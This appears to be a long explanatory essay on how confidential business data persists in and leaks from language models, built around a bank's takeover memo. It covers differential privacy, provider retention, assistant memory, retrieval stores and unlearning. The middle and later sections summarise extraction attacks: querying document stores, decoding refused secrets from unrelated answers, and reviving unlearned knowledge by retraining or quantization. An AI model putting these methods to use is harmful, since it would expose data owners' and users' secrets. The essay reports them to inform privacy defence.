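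Evan Brown calls the result a "knowledge leak". The vendor's system helps the competitor catch the same faults early, even though the competitor never sees a document. A contract may say that the manufacturer owns its data and that the vendor must delete it when the contract ends, but deleting the records may not delete what the system learned from them. Brown also mentions a real case, the proposed sale of a large airline's de-identified business records, including years of internal communications, to a technology company that has said they could be useful for training AI.

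The vendor can reasonably reply that not every useful pattern is somebody's secret. If ten other customers run the same machines, their records may show the same warning signs, and the system would have learned them anyway. Whether the manufacturer has lost anything then depends on how much worse the system would be without the manufacturer's records, and only the vendor can test that.

Removing names can also fail to hide identities. A memo with "Alder" and "Birch" blacked out might still describe a $42 bid for the second-largest maker of hearing aids in Ohio, and a trader could work out which companies were involved. Hannah Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that removal software works best on secrets with a fixed format, such as social security numbers, and can miss even those if someone writes the digits out in words.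 In one of their examples, Alice tells Bob about her divorce and he asks who will get custody of the children. Deleting her message would leave his question, which reveals the divorce.

### Limiting the influence of each record

A developer could instead limit how much any record can influence the model, without first having to decide which parts are secret. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit of this kind. It relies on the fact that training involves chance, so that the same data can produce different models. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

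P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D could be the bank's files with the Alder memo, and D′ the same files without it. M(D) is the model trained on D, and P is a probability over the random choices made in training. S can be any group of possible models, such as all those that would answer "$42" when asked what Alder will bid. Adding the memo can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus δ (delta), a small allowance that developers set close to zero. If ε (epsilon) and δ were both zero, the memo would make no difference. A larger ε gives weaker protection.

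The most common method changes the training step described earlier. For each record, the program calculates how that record would change the weights and shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the weights. The size limit prevents any one record from changing the weights very much, and the noise helps hide the change it does make.

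The definition covers every possible S, so the bank doesn't need to guess which questions a trader might ask. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no calculation on the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. So fine-tuning on unrelated books, which brought out memorized novels in earlier experiments, could not weaken it.

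If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, the limit is a factor of e^ε, or about 7.4. If 1% of training runs without the memo would produce a model that answers "$42" by luck, at most 7.4% of runs with the memo could do so. The limit also applies to what an outsider can infer. If a trader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the memo was in the training data, no amount of questioning the model should make them more than 88% sure.

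But this limit applies to a secret that appears in only one record. When it appears in k records, ε becomes kε. With two documents the factor is e⁴, or about 55, so up to 55% of runs could give the right price. With three, the limit rises to 99.8%. If the $42 appears in 40 documents, as it easily could counting drafts and emails, ε is 80, the factor is about 5.5 × 10³⁴, and the guarantee rules out practically nothing. The allowance δ grows as well. To keep ε at 2 for all 40 documents, the bank would have to train with ε = 0.05 for each, which requires far more noise.

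### What private training costs

The best-known language model trained this way from the start is Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with 1 billion weights. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a 2,000-token memo would take up at least two units and have an ε of 4 as a whole. The data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so in the worst case the memo would fill 14 sequences and have an ε of 28.

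Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 answered 39.8%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending for a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1% and Gemma 3 scored 61.0%. GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019, scored 6.0% on TriviaQA and 47.9% on HellaSwag. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. Gemma 3's newer training recipe may also explain some of its lead over VaultGemma.

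*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mix of data but has twice as many weights. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, and software checked the claims. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% of Gemma 2's. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, although the articles used for checking were written after it was trained.

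They also tested private fine-tuning, which is closer to what the bank would do. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about these AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised it only to 33.8%. With ε = 8 it was 31.6%, so the model seems to have learned nothing useful about the new topics. That is reassuring for a secret such as Alder's bid, but it makes the training pointless if the bank wanted the model to learn from its files.

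*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) describes a model pretrained on chest X-rays using differential privacy, with ε = 7.93 for each image. That guarantee allows one image to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 2,800. For a patient with four X-rays in the data, ε would be nearly 32.

### Secrets spread across many records

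The main objection to differential privacy for text is that secrets do not stay within one record. Hannah Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publishing. The leak remained secret even though it appeared in thousands of messages. But when a guarantee applies to each message separately, its protection weakens every time the information is repeated.

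Sinha and McKenna of Google explain that VaultGemma essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The same applies to exact text. Google found no memorization in about a million samples of training data. But in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

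Even when the guarantee no longer rules anything out, the secret may not leak, because the formula gives the worst case and actual leakage is often much smaller. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a set of invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without privacy protection, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε = 13 or less the model did not learn even those facts, which appeared 900 times in total. GPT-2 is a small model, so a larger one might need fewer repetitions. But on this evidence, 40 copies of the Alder price could be much safer than an ε of 80 suggests, though the bank couldn't prove that from the guarantee.

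A developer can also protect a larger unit. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) did this early on by protecting everything a user had typed, because one person may type the same sensitive phrase many times. Hannah Brown and colleagues reply that other people may repeat a user's secret in their own messages. The bank has an advantage over a developer that trains on the open web, because it probably files documents by deal. It could treat the whole folder on Alder's bid as one record with an ε of 2. That would cover all 40 documents, provided nobody had mentioned the bid in another deal's files. But the bank might have only a few hundred deals, and with so few records it is hard to add enough noise and still learn anything.

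Larger units would do little to help the manufacturer in Evan Brown's example. Differential privacy hides what is particular to one record but lets a model learn what many records have in common, such as the link between vibration, temperature and later failures. If the vendor agreed to treat all the manufacturer's files as a single record, its system could learn very little that only this manufacturer knew, but the vendor would then have little reason to want the files.

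## What happens to data supplied at run time

A model's weights do not change when it answers a question about the Alder memo, but the system it runs in may store the memo in several places and bring it back in later sessions. Yet the case for a stricter rule on training partly assumes that data supplied at run time stays within one session and reaches only the person who supplied it.

### Where copies remain

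Under OpenAI's terms for its API, copies of the memo could remain in at least five places:

| Where a copy may remain | Who can reach it | For how long | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of intermediate calculations | OpenAI's servers | Up to 24 hours | It expires |
| Abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI's software, and sometimes its reviewers | Normally up to 30 days | It expires, unless the law or safety work requires longer |
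| Saved response | The customer's software | 30 days by default | The customer can turn saving off |
| Saved conversation or agent's notes | The customer's software and agents | Until deleted | The customer deletes it |
| Search index built from documents | Anyone whose requests search it | Until deleted | The customer deletes it, and OpenAI erases it 30 days later |

Zero data retention covers only some of these. It keeps the customer's text out of the abuse log and turns off saved responses, but a customer with it can still create conversations and search indexes, which OpenAI stores as usual. If an agent sends the memo to another company's tool, that company's retention terms apply. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models, with advance notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read text that automatic classifiers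 flag.

Anthropic's API has a similar 30-day limit. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists exceptions for services whose retention the customer controls, for enforcing its usage policy and for complying with the law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring business users of its most capable models to accept 30 days of retention. It dropped the rule less than three months later under pressure from those customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A large takeover can easily take longer than the rule lasted, so a bank can't assume the terms on the day of an upload will still apply when the deal closes.

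The terms differ for personal accounts. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to erase a deleted chat from back-end storage within 30 days. But if the user has agreed to training, the company keeps chats for up to five years, including old ones that the user resumes. A banker who discussed Alder in a chat in March, agreed to training in May and resumed the chat in June would have turned it into possible training data.

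### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now carry information from one session to the next. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the usual design, in which software extracts short statements about the user, either at each turn (as in ChatGPT) or at the end of a session (as in Claude), and often places all of them in the context of every new session. One statement might be that the user, a banker, is advising Alder on a $42 bid for Birch. The price would then be in the model's context weeks later, while it drafts a letter to the banker's landlord.

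*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep personal facts out of messages where they don't belong. It used ten invented people, each with about 147 recorded facts about health, money, relationships and other matters, and had models write messages to recipients such as employers and loan officers. For each message, some facts were necessary and others inappropriate. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it wrote each message five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because it leaked different facts on different attempts. Across eight models, the five-attempt figure ranged from 15% to 69%.

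Those models are now old, but a test from November 2026 gives no reason to think the problem has gone away. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, connected GPT-5.6 Luna to five memory systems and gave it 729 writing tasks. Without memory, it leaked at least one private detail in 3% of them. With memory, it did so in 58% to 72%. Turning memory off would reduce leaks, but only 34% of the messages were helpful without it, compared with 75% to 95% with it. A filter that checked each memory before passing it to the model cut one system's leak rate from 58% to 32%, and helpfulness fell by only about five percentage points. The researchers ran the model with its reasoning turned off, so it might leak less with reasoning on.

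They also asked the assistants to forget 100 facts. The best system, their own prototype MilaMem, stopped revealing 47 of them, another stopped revealing 19, and the other three none. Some of the zeros reflect the test setup. One product, for example, can delete individual records, but the researchers had not connected that feature. MilaMem hides a "deleted" memory from searches but leaves it in a raw log, so its 47 successes were not full deletions. A banker could ask the assistant to forget the price and confirm that it no longer gave the answer, while the price remained in the log.

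Memory may even lead users to reveal more about themselves. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared agents with and without memory over 80 sessions. By the later sessions, memory had increased the leakage of personal information with every model tested. In a small pilot, eight people tried not to state certain facts about themselves, and more of those facts could be inferred about each of them when memory was on.

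These leaks all start from one person's memory store, but when several people share an agent, information can spread without leaving the system. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents with several users, treats a single shared agent as exposing everything to everyone. In other designs, much of the improper exposure involved facts that the task needed but that one of the users should not have seen. Alder's price is one such fact, because the bankers need it but the traders must not have it.

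Training can make run-time leaks worse even if the training data contains no secrets. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to bring up stored memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Exact copies from a document store

A model with a memo in its context can copy it word for word, even if the memo exists in only one version and no model ever trained on it. Recovering text from weights works poorly for documents that appeared only once in the training data, and may get details wrong, such as giving a price of $47 instead of $42. A run-time leak can therefore be more complete than one from the weights.

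*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks on retrieval systems, which answer questions from a document store. The attacker could only send 200 questions and read the answers. If each search fetches k passages, 200 questions can expose at most 200 × k of them. The same documents could be much more or less exposed depending on which model answered the questions. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful attack obtained 88.3% of that maximum from a store of Enron emails, and the passages matched the originals almost word for word. With DeepSeek-V3, the same attack obtained only 6.8%, although a different attack obtained 64.4%.

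Wang and Asokan could recover addresses from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails only by supplying the text before each one. The attacker in the retrieval tests needed only a rough idea of what the data store was about, which any employee of the bank would have.

A model that refuses to reveal a secret may still leak it through its other answers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, put random numbers in the contexts of eight commercial models with instructions to keep them secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the numbers. The researchers then trained separate software to guess the numbers from the models' answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. It identified every two-digit number given to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with the 1% expected from random guessing. It also identified 82% of the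 four-digit numbers given to Opus. For two of the eight models, it did no better than chance on numbers with four or more digits.

This result is a concern for the bank because a bid of $42 is a two-digit number, but the attack needs favorable conditions. The figures come from the prompts that worked best for the attacker, who had to know the length of the secret. The model also needed an instruction that singled out the protected value. A trader could exploit this only if the assistant had the price in its context while answering the trader's questions. If only the deal team's sessions contain the price, the trader's sessions hold nothing to decode.

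### Logs that outlived a deletion policy

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data it would otherwise erase. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. On May 13, 2025, the magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted by Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers. Enterprise and education customers were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their text.

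The parties later agreed to end this duty as of September 26, 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of mostly news-related web domains.

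The same lawsuit gave outsiders access to stored conversations. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion chats, then a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected, lost an appeal to the district judge and complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* explains that the company first removed or masked personal details and restricted copying. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the magistrate judge also ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs.

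The 20 million chats all predate the preservation order, so a conversation can reach opposing lawyers simply because the provider still had it. A banker who discussed the Alder bid in one of them would not have broken any rule about training, but masking names might not have hidden which companies were involved.

### Reading as a temporary change of weights

In the cases described so far, the model's weights stay fixed and only ordinary computer records persist. Some researchers question whether reading a document is as different from training on it as this suggests.

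In each block of a typical language model, a layer called attention combines the current token with information from the context, and an ordinary network then processes the result. Let a be the attention layer's output for a token when the memo is absent, and a′ its output when the memo is present. The network starts by multiplying this output by a table of weights, W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing the memo and changing the weights by

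ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives exactly the same result. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), which is the difference the memo made. With single numbers in place of tables, suppose W = 3, a = 2 and a′ = 4. The model with the memo computes 3 × 4 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 3, and the model without the memo but with the changed weight computes 6 × 2 = 12. The researchers checked the full version in a ten-layer model trained on simple numerical problems, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

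This weight change describes what the context does, but no computer carries it out. It depends on a, so it differs for every token the model processes, and no changed weight remains for the next user when the session ends. It therefore does not show that every upload is a small act of training, or that a "no training" clause must either forbid all use of the memo or mean nothing. The experiments also used models trained on numerical problems, and a follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), still lists models trained on language as future work.

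Dherin and colleagues also show how to make the change permanent. They calculated the weight changes for up to 100 sample queries, then found the single fixed change that best fitted them all, which they call a "thought patch". In a one-layer model, the patch also worked fairly well on new queries. Saving such a patch for the Alder memo would put the memo's influence into the weights without an ordinary training run. A clause that defines training by the procedure would not cover this, but one that forbids adjusting weights with customer data would.

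### Cartridges, test-time training and client adapters

More practical methods also fall between training on data and supplying it at run time. As a model processes a document, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and stores them in a cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the document before producing each new token. The cache becomes very large for long documents. Llama 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens.

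Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replaced the cache a model builds when it reads documents with a much smaller one trained in advance. The model first writes practice conversations about the documents. Training then adjusts the small cache, called a cartridge, until the model using it predicts nearly the same next tokens as it would with the documents in context. The model's weights don't change. The cartridge matched the performance of having the documents in context while using 38.6 times less memory. A simpler version, trained to predict the documents' text, memorized the text perfectly but handled other questions badly.

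Whether a "no training" clause permits a cartridge depends on the wording. OpenAI promises not to use API data "to train or improve OpenAI models", and a provider that made a cartridge from the Alder files could fairly say that it had not changed its model. If the clause forbade using the files for any machine learning, making the cartridge would break it, because the provider would have run the usual training procedure on the files and kept the result. The cartridge might contain the memo word for word, and loading it can affect answers to unrelated questions, a problem that *Cartridges++* (2026) tries to fix.

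Test-time training goes further. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe designs such as Titans and TTT, which have a fixed-size internal memory and update it as they read, using steps similar to those of ordinary training. In 2025 these designs had to be trained from scratch, and nobody had validated them at large scale. Taken literally, a ban on adjusting weights could prohibit even giving such a model the memo to read. That would make little sense if the provider reset the memory after each session, because the memo would last no longer than in an ordinary context. If the provider saved the updated memory and used it for other people, the ban would serve its purpose.

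Adapters are the easiest to classify technically, though contracts can still make their status unclear. A provider leaves its general model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, the adapter, on one client's files, often with LoRA. This is fine-tuning, so the files are used for training. Yet OpenAI's table of data controls has "No" for its fine-tuning service under "Data used for training". The column evidently refers to training OpenAI's general models, but a bank that reads the table quickly might think that its adapter contains nothing from its deals.

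### A test by persistence, reach and revocability

Three questions are a better guide to the danger in these cases than the method used: how long can the memo affect answers, who can receive those answers, and can somebody remove the memo without replacing everything else? This table applies those questions, assuming that the software and permissions work as intended.

| What happens to the memo | How long it can affect answers | Whose answers it can affect | What removing it takes |
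|---|---|---|---|
| One banker uploads it with zero data retention | One session | The banker's | Nothing |
| An assistant saves it to memory | Until deleted | The banker's, in any later session | Deleting the entry and any raw log |
| The bank puts it in a store that all staff can search | Until deleted | Everyone's at the bank | Deleting the file and its index entry |
| A model trains on it at test time, then resets | One session | The banker's | Nothing |
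| The deal team has a cartridge made from its files | As long as the cartridge exists | The deal team's | Making a new cartridge without it |
| The bank trains one adapter for all staff | As long as the adapter exists | Everyone's at the bank | Training a new adapter without it |
| The provider trains its general model on it | As long as the model exists | Every customer's | Changing or replacing the model |

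By this test, the searchable store is more dangerous than the deal team's cartridge while the bid is secret, because the store puts an exact copy within reach of every trader. Yet only the cartridge involves training. The first premise of the argument for a stricter training rule therefore holds when data is uploaded once and not saved, but fails for several of the ways banks and other businesses now use these systems.

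Data is easier to remove when it is supplied at run time than when it is used for training. An engineer can delete one memo from a store without affecting the other documents. A cartridge or adapter combines many documents, so removing one normally means retraining the whole file. This is manageable for a small file but very expensive for a general model. Even with run-time use, removal can be difficult because the engineer has to find every copy, and a court may forbid the deletion.

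Lawyers may reasonably object that a three-part test invites argument about each part, while everybody can follow the short rule "do not train". The objection is stronger because reach depends on permissions that change from week to week. A contract could keep the short rule and add a second one: no index, memory, cartridge, adapter or other file made from the Alder papers may serve anyone outside the deal team, and the bank must be able to delete all such files when the deal is over.

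## Whether training exposure can be undone

The bank can delete the Alder memo from its training data and train a new model whose weights don't depend on the memo. So the case for a stricter rule on training relies on an assumption that isn't literally true, that nobody can remove a record from a model's weights. But retraining is expensive, and enormously so for a general model trained on trillions of tokens. Researchers who study unlearning are looking for a cheaper way to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

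### Exact and approximate unlearning

Because two training runs on the same files give different weights, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define success by probabilities. With D and D′ again standing for the bank's files with and without the memo, and M for the training method, an unlearning procedure U is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

P[U(M(D)) ∈ S] = P[M(D′) ∈ S]

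Someone who saw only the final model could not tell whether the bank had unlearned the memo or had never trained on it.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the unlearned model and one retrained without the data. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) explains that the permitted difference can take the same form as in differential privacy, a factor of e^ε plus δ. But few methods for language models come with a proven limit of this kind. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies only check whether the model's answers look right.

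Both definitions compare the result with a retrained model, which may still have learned the secret. If an email that stays in the data also mentions the $42, a model retrained without the memo can learn the price from the email, and a perfect unlearning procedure should leave the price in the model. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and keeping "unlearning" for removing everything the model has learned about a subject.

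The bank wants to protect the price, so it would have to find every document that reveals or implies it, not just the memo. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested unlearning on family relationships, where removing one fact can mean removing more than ten others that imply it. Across 55 target facts, none of the four methods reached 0.8 on both removing the necessary facts and keeping the rest.

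### Retraining only part of the work

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate model on each, with nothing shared between the models. At run time, the system combines their answers by vote. If the bank divided its files evenly over 20 shards, the Alder memo would influence only one model. To remove it, the bank would retrain that model on the rest of its shard, which is about a twentieth of the original work. The bank can shorten retraining further by adding each shard's data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice. It would then retrain from the last copy saved before the memo was added.

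The saving shrinks when many records must be removed. If 40 documents mention the bid and the bank has distributed them at random among 20 shards, about 20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 17 shards will contain at least one of them, and the bank will redo about 87% of the work. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, removing 8 records from a set of shopping data was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. Removing 39 from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, was only 1.36 times as fast.

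Sharding also makes the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on simple tasks but by 19.45 points on ImageNet. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the ImageNet loss to about 2 points, which is encouraging for a bank that would fine-tune an existing model anyway.

But these were classifiers, which only choose from a fixed list of labels. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers sharding rarely practical for modern language models because it needs special training software and far more storage. Another survey, *SoK* (2026), explains that more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave the developer with more models to train and store.

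In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) avoid keeping many models. They fine-tune a copy of the model on each client's data, record how the weights changed, and add all the changes to the original weights. To remove a client, they subtract that client's change. In a test on tweets from 500 users, this took 1/250 of the computing needed to retrain on the pooled data. Simple merging reduces accuracy as the number of clients grows, so they also give each client a mask that selects the merged weights relevant to that client. With the masks, accuracy on the tweets matched that of ordinary fine-tuning.

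To save space, the method discards each client's change after merging it and recomputes it when the client asks to leave, so the provider must still have the client's data at that point. A provider that had already deleted the Alder files could not recompute their change to subtract it.

Developers can also replay the original training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the data, the random choices and the step sizes, and saved copies of the model during training. To delete a record, the software goes back to a copy saved before the record first appeared and repeats the training from there with the record's contribution set to zero. With a model of 2.8 billion weights, the replayed model matched a separately run reference in every weight. But deleting a random 5% of the records took almost as long as the original run (3,136 seconds compared with 3,183).

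The earliest of m randomly placed records falls, on average, about 1/(m + 1) of the way through training, so the developer has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training. This table shows the results of that formula and the sharding calculation for the bank, assuming one pass through the data, ideally timed copies and no slicing.

| Method | Work to remove one memo | 40 documents scattered at random | 40 documents kept together |
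|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| 20 shards | 5% | About 87% | 5% |
| Replay from a saved copy | About 50% on average | About 98% | About 50% on average |
| Separate fine-tuning for each deal, then merging | One deal's fine-tuning | Up to 40 deals' fine-tuning | One deal's fine-tuning |

Good records of the training data matter as much as the choice of unlearning method. Exact methods that take less computation than full retraining have to be in place before training begins. Nearly all providers have trained models without them, so exact unlearning of those models requires full retraining.

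### How approximate methods change the weights

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust it. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η∇L

Each step raises the loss on the memo, so "42" becomes less probable after "Alder will bid $". But the loss has no upper limit, and the program can go on raising it until the model writes nonsense. Developers therefore add text that they want the model to keep, and minimize

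−L(memo) + α · L(text to keep)

where α sets how strongly to protect the other text. In one set of results cited by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of the model's usefulness on other material, while a version with protection cost 18%. A variant called negative preference optimization treats the memo's wording as a rejected answer, with a penalty designed not to grow without limit.

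Training the model to refuse is simpler. The developer writes questions about Alder's bid, pairs each with a reply such as "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Preference training can do the same by rewarding the refusal over the real answer. Either way, the model learns when to decline, but its weights may still contain the price.

Other methods scramble the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. The best known, RMU, chooses a random direction u and a size c. In the notation of *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), slightly simplified, it trains the model to minimize the average over the memo's tokens t of

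‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the representation of token t at a chosen layer. A second term keeps the representations of other text close to their original values. If this works, the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal from every sentence in the memo.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test unlearning methods on two benchmarks from 2024. One of them, TOFU, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. The tester fine-tunes a model on all of them, unlearns 1%, 5% or 10%, and compares the result with a model that was never trained on those answers. For each question, TOFU measures the probability the model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' scores follow the same distribution.

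MUSE tests unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It checks whether the model can still continue the deleted text or answer questions about it, and whether its training on that text can still be detected. It also checks whether the model retains knowledge of related material, and whether the method still works for larger deletions and repeated requests.

Yoon and colleagues object that several later studies ran TOFU without the retrained model and counted wrong answers as success. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score this way, even though a retrained model would answer some of them correctly from what it learned elsewhere.

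*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison of unlearning methods. It scored eleven methods on whether they removed the requested data, preserved the rest, hid the deletion from outsiders, and gave the provider measurable evidence of it. On TOFU's 10% deletion task, no method met all four criteria, and ten failed to preserve the rest.

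Tiwary and colleagues then added their own remedy. The original model drafts each answer, and software compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to it. If the original model assigns a much higher probability, the draft probably relies on deleted data, so the software rejects it and tries again. This raised the average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge from about 0.75 to about 0.90, although the system still scored below a retrained model on knowledge of the retained data. The provider also has to keep running the original model, whose weights the user wanted cleaned.

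### Knowledge that comes back

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. One of its datasets lists major events of the 20th century and their years, divided into five groups of 157. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event hardly helps in guessing the year of another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers. Yet the retraining restored at least 88% of the model's pre-unlearning accuracy for every method they tried, including gradient ascent and RMU, whenever the unlearning had left the model's other knowledge mostly intact.

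Their results also suggest that facts from fine-tuning are harder to bring back than facts from pretraining. That would help the bank, but it also means that benchmarks such as TOFU, which use models fine-tuned on invented facts, may make the methods look more effective than they are.

Xu and colleagues got a similar result with the model Yi-6B. One form of gradient ascent cut accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to 66–71%, depending on the settings, and a single round of fine-tuning restored it to about 77%. This is weaker evidence, because the fine-tuning used the targeted text itself and could have taught it to the model again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) proposes a fairer standard, which counts relearning as evidence only if it is faster than in a model that never saw the data. Xu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on unrelated text restored performance, but more slowly. In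 one case they could not reverse a targeted deletion, so lasting removal may be possible.

Knowledge can return even when nobody trains the model again. To run a model on cheaper hardware, engineers often store its weights with fewer bits, rounding each to the nearest permitted value. Zhang and colleagues give the spacing between permitted values as

Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.52 to 0.54. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1 and both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Unlearning methods make small changes in order to protect the model's other abilities, so coarse rounding can undo much of their work. Among methods with such protection, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision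 and 83% at 4 bits.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found the same problem in Llama 2 7B. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent held after rounding, but only because it had badly damaged the model. Newer methods do better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), little verbatim text from either MUSE dataset was recoverable at 4 bits, though the score for answering questions about the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Developers can probably fix the rounding problem, but recovery through further training looks harder to prevent.

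### When hiding may be enough

A provider can reply that these attacks require control of the weights, which outsiders don't have. A trader using the bank's assistant can't retrain it or store it at lower precision. The trader can only type questions, and the bank logs them, limits their number and filters the answers. If a secret expires when the bid is published, the bank might need only a few weeks of reliable refusals. Yoon and colleagues accept that this is often enough when the only concern is what users can see.

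It is a good reply, but it depends on the provider keeping tight control. Customers who can fine-tune a model can bring out text that never appears in its ordinary answers, as the experiments with novels showed. The bank's own engineers could do the same by accident if they compressed the model to save money. Users may also be able to recover text just by asking questions. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which rewording a question or asking it in another language recovered supposedly forgotten content. A refusal can also give the trader valuable information, for example if the assistant discusses ten other possible takeover targets but declines to discuss Birch.

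Hiding the data also doesn't remedy the complaint that a company profited from data it had no right to use. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a model on another company's worked solutions to math problems without permission. The developer could make the model refuse those exact problems, but the model would still reason better for having trained on them. Similarly, a vendor could block every question about the manufacturer's failure records while its system kept using them to predict faults for competitors.

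### Removing data, inferences and outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the confusion about unlearning to people treating different aims as one, when achieving one does not achieve the others. Someone who asks a company to "delete my data from the model" might want the company to remove the records from training, remove what was inferred from them, or stop the model from producing certain answers.

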